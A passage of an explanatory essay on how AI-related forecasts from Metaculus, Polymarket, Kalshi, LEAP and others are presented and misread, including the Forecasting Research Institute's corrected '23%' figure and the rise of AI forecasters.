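| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Kalshi on a company announcing AGI before 2029: 64% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | A robot passing the coffee test by the end of 2028: 81% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | – |

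Suppose a platform gives an AI bill a 45% chance of becoming law. An official briefing a minister would call this a "realistic possibility". If the forecast rises to 60% by the next briefing, the official would call it "likely or probable", and a minister who sees only the words may think something decisive has happened. But a larger rise, from 55% to 75%, would not change the official term.

The Metaculus forecast for general AI shifted similarly in the summer of 2026. In June, the crowd put the chance of general AI by the end of 2032 at just under 50%. By late July it was about 59%, assuming probability is spread evenly between the median and the upper quartile. The official term would have changed from "realistic possibility" to "likely or probable" within weeks. The LEAP experts' answers, under a stricter definition, imply a chance below 20%, which would be "highly unlikely" or lower.

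About a quarter of whole-number percentages fall between the bands and have no official term. This is a minor problem for an analyst who chooses a band directly, but a platform produces a number that someone must then match to a band. In mid-May, when Polymarket's contract on the AI safety bill stood at 23%, it was between "unlikely" and "highly unlikely". A market with a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40 is even harder to describe, because the bid is "unlikely", the ask is a "realistic possibility", and the displayed 37% has no term.

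The gaps between bands are five points wide, so a five-point change can move a price from the top of one band to the bottom of the next. Ibrahim and Zaki's median estimate of the cost of moving a technology market that far was $8,144. For roughly that sum, someone could change "realistic possibility" to "likely or probable" in a briefing that relied on such a market. An official can limit the damage by printing the market's current percentage beside the term, along with its percentage from a month earlier.

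The yardstick can also change how people read ordinary prose. The Government Office for Science writes that many experts consider an existential threat from frontier AI "highly unlikely", which means 10% to 20% on the yardstick. The sceptical superforecasters in the conditional-trees study put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.25% on average, which is a "remote chance". The worried experts' estimate of about 17% would count as "highly unlikely".

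The two sets of figures aren't quite comparable, because the office includes societal collapse as well as extinction, and it was probably using the phrase in its everyday sense. But a civil servant who knows the yardstick could reasonably conclude that many experts put the risk of catastrophe at one in ten or more.

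## Publishing a forecast so that it is not misread

People who quote a forecast tend to copy the number and wording at the top of the publisher's page, so publishers can prevent many mistakes that reporters and officials would otherwise have to catch.

### The number at the top

The table compares how four platforms presented one question each about AGI in 2026.

| Platform | Question | Main figure | What the figure is | Shown with it |
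|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | When will someone announce the first general AI system? | 8 November 2030 | Median | Interquartile range and number of forecasters |
| Manifold | A copy of the same question | 2,036.38 | Mean year | Number of traders |
| Polymarket | Will OpenAI announce AGI by the end of 2026? | 16% | Midpoint of bid and ask, or the last trade | Bids, asks and trading volume |
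| Kalshi | Will any company announce AGI before 2029? | 64% | Market price | Trading volume, but no number of traders |

Two of these figures are stated far more precisely than the forecasts justify. The decimals in the Manifold figure correspond to the middle of May 2036, but the market had only 23 traders. In December 2024, the page for Anthony Aguirre's question about weakly general AI gave the median as 12:44 on 11 December 2026, although the interquartile range was more than four years wide.

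Giving a forecast to the minute, such as 12:44, is too precise, and even giving the month can be. The Metaculus median for general AI was September 2032 in a copy Longterm Wiki saved on 15 March 2026, and August in the copy it saved on 20 March. A headline figure of "late 2030" would stay accurate for longer, and the exact date could go further down the page for readers who want to check it.

A publisher can also lose the range in a redesign. In October 2025, the headline on Anthony Aguirre's question was "Current estimate 17 Oct 2027", with no range beside it and no mention that the date was a median. Two related questions further down the page had ranges. In 2026, developers at Metaculus were working on a simplified "consumer view" in which the value, range and distribution change as the reader moves along a timeline. That would keep the range next to the number.

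### Which range to print

A range can show how unsure each forecaster is, how much the forecasters disagree, or both. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first full report on LEAP, give all three. The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030. Three ranges go with that number:

- **10% to 40%** holds the middle half of the experts' own best estimates, so it measures disagreement.
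- **8% to 35%** is a typical expert's own range, so it measures uncertainty.
- **7% to 46%** combines the two.

Across all the questions, about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement among the forecasters and about half from their individual uncertainty. A publisher who prints a range that reflects only one of these therefore makes the future look more predictable than the panel thinks it is.

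Murphy and colleagues warn under one chart that its bands "are not confidence intervals". They also state some percentiles in words, for example that the median expert gives a 75% chance that AI will assist with at least 9% of US work hours in 2030. This wording is much easier to quote correctly than "25th percentile: 9%".

### Charts and posts that leave the page

In June 2023, a Metaculus staff member announced interactive charts that anyone could embed in a website (christian, 2023, *christian's Quick takes*). According to Metaculus, users can choose a light or dark theme and set the chart's height and width. These options change only how the chart looks, so a writer still has to explain what would settle the question.

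A live chart keeps updating after an article is published, so it can stop matching the text, as may have happened with the Polymarket odds in a Substack note about Anthropic. An image keeps showing the old number after the forecast changes. Printing the date inside the chart or image would help with both problems.

Social media posts leave out even more. Polymarket's post on the Clarity Act had no deadline, and Kalshi's odds often reach viewers as a line on a television ticker. In March 2025 Metaculus (2025) reposted a Bluesky message saying that 19% "of Metaculus forecasters say" bird flu will spread between humans. The 19% was the probability the crowd gave to that event, so Metaculus had passed on a misreading of its own forecast. The message also called the range of 12% to 26% a 95% confidence interval, though it was probably the middle half of the forecasts.

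The *Metaculus* page on the news site Improve the News lists "There is a 40% chance that OpenAI will file for an IPO by 2026" as a claim from Metaculus. The page gives neither the date of the forecast nor the number of forecasters. Readers also can't tell whether "by 2026" means by the start or the end of that year.

Platforms could reduce these errors by offering a sentence to copy next to the chart. For the OpenAI contract, it might be:

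> On 27 April 2026, traders on Polymarket gave OpenAI a 16% chance of announcing by the end of the year that it has created AGI.

Most people in a hurry would probably paste that rather than write their own version.

### A warning can't repair a layout

AI Digest warns readers not to treat the specific months and years in its timeline as definitive, but the timeline places each of its 123 forecasts at a specific month. A reader who scrolls straight to the forecasts may never see the warning.

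Some of the months are also confusing. The entry "AGI is achieved before 2028" is labeled "32% by Mar" and appears at March 2028, more than two months after the deadline in its title. March is probably when the original question closes. Anyone who copied the label would give the wrong deadline.

The timeline is introduced as "what to expect", but 46 of its 123 forecasts are below 50%. It includes a global pause in AI development at 29% and mass unemployment caused by AI at 15%. Forecasters thought neither was likely by the date shown, yet on a timeline both look like scheduled events. Listing the forecasts by probability would avoid this without the need for a warning.

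The short titles also leave out the criteria. One entry gives a 42% chance that language models will "experience qualia" (have conscious experiences). Philosophers don't agree on how anyone could establish that, so readers can hardly interpret the number without knowing who will decide and how. Manifold does better on its copy of the AGI question, putting the full criteria directly below the number.

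Published criteria help only if they are consistent. The Forecasting Research Institute's post about its spring 2026 survey defines AGI in the main text as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote requires it to beat "top human performance". A reader who checked only the footnote would report a harder test than the one in the main text.

The best warnings identify a forecast's specific weakness. For example, the AI Pathways forecasts are labelled "low to moderate resilience", which means that a little new information could change them. A warning of "limited precision" would be less useful because it could apply to any forecast.

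### How LEAP's 23% became a probability

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a result about rapid AI progress and described it incorrectly. Its panel's first survey had set out three scenarios for the end of 2030, one rapid, one slow and one in between. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms every human software engineer. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant that rarely solves difficult problems in new ways.

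Survey respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. They did not estimate how likely each scenario was. The experts' average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. The exact question was in a footnote on page 45 and in an appendix.

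An expected share of the panel can be very different from a probability. Suppose one expert thinks that 90% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario if it comes true, and that 20% will choose it even if it doesn't. If this expert puts the chance of rapid progress at *p*, the expected share is:

0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)

This equals 23% when *p* is about 4%. Suppose another expert expects 60% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario if it comes true and 5% if it doesn't. If this expert answers 23%, they think the rapid scenario has about a 33% chance of coming true. The published figure could therefore reflect a belief of about 4% or about 33%.

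Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake. Bouchard first objected that the 23% was for the best match among three scenarios, so it wasn't the chance that everything in the rapid scenario would happen. The institute quickly agreed to make that clear. Bouchard then argued that the answers weren't probabilities at all, and compared them to a forecast that Joe Biden would get 55% of the vote, which is not a 55% chance that he wins.

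The institute at first defended calling the answers probabilities. A blogger who writes as titotal persuaded Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger, two of the report's authors, that this was wrong. By 2 December the institute had corrected both the report and its online announcement. In the new wording, the average expert thought 23% of LEAP panelists would choose the rapid scenario.

The institute asked such a roundabout question because it wants to score its panelists' accuracy. People may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but a vote by the panel gives a definite result. Karger also thought it useful to have a stubborn expert predict what other experts would say. He pointed out that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, so the error didn't overturn any of them.

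That is fair, but this was one of only a few questions about AI progress as a whole, so it was an obvious one to quote. Even with the correction, readers can't be sure what the panelists meant. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it. If others did too, the 23% mixes probabilities with expected shares. Titotal suggested asking people for their own probability first and adding a separate question that the institute could score, which would have avoided most of the confusion.

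### Where the correction didn't reach

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that experts gave tech leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening". The article carries no correction. It also omits that the 23% was for the best match, so the claim became simpler and more wrong at each step. A copy of the report on the website ETC Journal also still has the "23% chance".

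Wladawsky-Berger (2025) blogged about the survey that December and reported it correctly because he quoted the corrected sentence. His post and Gizmodo's suggest that most writers will repeat the publisher's wording, though two articles are too few to show how common this is.

A hurried reader could still misread the corrected wording, turning "23% of panelists will say" into "23% of experts expect rapid progress", which is also wrong. The mistake is easier to make because the same report uses 23% for an actual share of the experts, those whose best estimate was that AI would score at least 90% on a difficult mathematics benchmark by 2030. A publisher that includes both kinds of number in one report should explain the difference.

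### Do readers need the reasons?

An official or reporter can't do much with a probability alone. Someone who reads that an AI bill has a 13% chance of becoming law can't tell whether the main obstacle is the Senate, a veto or a lack of time, so they don't know what news should change the forecast.

Reasons also help readers combine forecasts. If three people each put a chance at 70% based on different evidence, the combined evidence may justify a higher figure, but not if all three are relying on the same article.

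LEAP publishes the reasons for its forecasts as well as the numbers. Its panelists wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three surveys, and the report summarises the arguments for high and low forecasts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The optimists' most common reason was a January 2025 claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one. Because the report includes this reason, readers who distrust company announcements can see that much of the optimism depended on one.

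Forecasters can also give similar numbers for different reasons, which readers can't see from the numbers alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some panelists attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble. Others thought better AI agents would let companies raise their revenues without hiring more people. If investment suddenly fell, the first group would feel vindicated and the second would have to reconsider.

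Forecasts about AI policy need written reasons more than weather forecasts do, because the subject is much less familiar and readers can't judge from experience whether the number is sensible. Sometimes the number is enough. Most people who check the chance of rain don't need the meteorology, and a sudden move in a forecast can alert readers to news they have missed. Written reasons may also be justifications that the forecaster thought of afterwards.

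### The platforms' answers

Forecasting platforms already contain plenty of reasoning, mostly in comments that few outsiders will read. The Metaculus question on weakly general AI had 565 comments by October 2025. Metaculus has tried three ways to make comments more useful.

An AI-written summary, which christian announced as a way to reveal the factors behind users' forecasts, saves time. But it can give a joke or a guess the same polished tone as a good argument, and it doesn't show which arguments moved the median, because many forecasters never comment.

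Another is a list of "key factors" that users vote on. In October 2025, the top factor on the weakly general AI question, with 27 votes, was that China would start a war with Taiwan first, which supposedly made an early date more likely. The second, with 22, was that AI would become a student at an arts university in Vienna. A more serious entry, about AI agents reliably completing long chains of steps, had one vote and was labelled as making general AI arrive later, which looks backwards. A reporter would have been better off having no reasons than relying on this list.

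The third idea is more promising. Metaculus has a "Changed my mind" button that forecasters can click when a comment affects their view, and on yes-or-no questions they can update their forecast at the same time. A list of comments that changed many forecasts would probably include few jokes, and it would at least show which arguments had persuaded people who were trying to be accurate.

For now, a short summary by a named person seems the safest choice for an important question. It should give the best argument on each side, link to the facts behind them and mention what would change the forecast.

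### Dates, outcomes and annulled questions

A page that compares several forecasts needs a date for each. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does this well. It was published by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. The "AI forecasts" in the title are forecasts made by AI, which the page compares with forecasts from experts and from Metaculus.

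| Source | Date of the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Mantic (AI) | 16 June |
| Preseen (AI) | 8 July and 21 July |
| FutureSearch (AI) | 7 to 27 July |
| Experts | Up to 27 July |
| Metaculus | 11 August |

The Metaculus forecasters had eight more weeks of news than Mantic. If they turn out to be more accurate, the extra news could be the whole explanation. Readers would have assumed the comparison was fair if the dates had been left out.

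Bright Line Watch also keeps questions on the page after Metaculus has settled or annulled them. Annulling a question means cancelling it without an answer, usually because of a problem with its wording. If publishers removed such questions, readers who followed an old link would find nothing, and nobody could see how often questions had been badly worded.

The dates still need careful reading. The top of the page gives 11 August as the last update, but Bright Line Watch checked the status of the questions on 19 August. The labels use the day Metaculus recorded an outcome, which may be later than the event. If something happened on 5 July and Metaculus recorded it on 10 August, a forecast from 20 July would look like a prediction even though its author could have read the answer in the news. Printing both the event date and the recording date would solve this.

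Publishers face a similar choice when they report their own accuracy. According to a comment under *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a 2023 analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Metaculus track-record page scored forecasts at the moment of resolution by default, which gave a Brier score of 0.092. Scoring them over the whole life of each question gave 0.126, about a third worse. The second figure is more relevant to a reader deciding whether to trust a forecast months ahead, because many answers are almost obvious by the end.

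### When anyone can order a forecast

AI forecasters that match the best humans on standard questions can now give numerical forecasts about almost anything. The best are specialised systems, but according to Alexander, general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind.

A reporter whose question isn't on any forecasting platform can now commission a forecast and receive it within hours, which is very useful. A campaign group can do the same and put the number in a press release that day, so the existence of a forecast no longer shows that anyone else cared about the question or checked its wording.

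The group can also ask an AI forecaster the same question several times and publish only the highest answer. If the answers vary around 30% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the highest of ten will be about 38% on average. Changing the wording or the model would give the group more answers to choose from. Metaculus shows the current forecast for a question on a single public page, but readers of the group's forecast would not see the nine answers it discarded.

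A forecast made by an AI system needs different details from a crowd forecast. Readers need the system's name and version, the date, the exact question, the number of runs, and who paid for the forecast. The number of forecasters is uninformative if one system made the forecast. Bright Line Watch gives the system and the dates, and it prints each system's reasons as supplied. Those reasons can be wrong even when the forecast is good, so a writer should check any fact taken from them.

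The system's record matters most, and it can quickly go out of date. In June 2025 Metaculus summed up a contest with the headline "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". Seventeen months later, the headline would have been a poor guide to the best AI forecasters. A good record for one version may also not apply to the next, though so far newer versions have generally been better.

A track record also needs to be long. If a system gives a 70% probability to a type of event that happens 60% of the time, reliably detecting the error would take about 180 settled questions. A company that advertises ten correct calls has therefore given very little evidence that its probabilities are accurate.

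The record also has to cover the right kind of question. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on standard ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional forecasts. The institute now plans to test forecasts of cause and effect in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

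Forecasters are also weaker at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one. In AI Digest's June list, the chance that Anthropic alone would solve one by December was 23%. The list doesn't include the rules or the number of forecasters, and one case proves little, but here an excellent general record would have been a bad reason to prefer the 5% forecast. Some of the experts Alexander consulted, however, don't think AI is unusually hard to forecast.

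### What has been tested

Only a few of these choices have experimental evidence behind them, and most of it comes from other subjects.

| Choice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A chance of winning or a share of the vote | Experiments, mostly on elections |
| Adding a margin of error | One election experiment, which found no effect on readers' estimates |
| Asking forecasters for a percentage or for odds | A survey experiment on extinction |
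| Printing a range beside a median date | Judgment |
| Putting the criteria next to the number | Judgment |
| Adding a general warning | Judgment |
| Publishing reasons or AI summaries | Judgment |
| Dating forecasts and keeping annulled questions | Judgment |

The extinction experiment had by far the largest effect. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people asked for a percentage. Among people asked for odds of one in some number, and shown examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. The experiment tested how forecasts are collected rather than how they are displayed, but it is a strong reason to print the question exactly as the forecasters saw it.

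A forecast needs a date because nobody can check the number without one. The value of the other choices depends on what readers notice, which a platform could test with a simple experiment. It could show half its visitors a card for the OpenAI contract with only the title and the price, and the other half a card that adds the deadline and one line of rules. Then it could ask both groups whether a press release from OpenAI would be enough to settle the contract.
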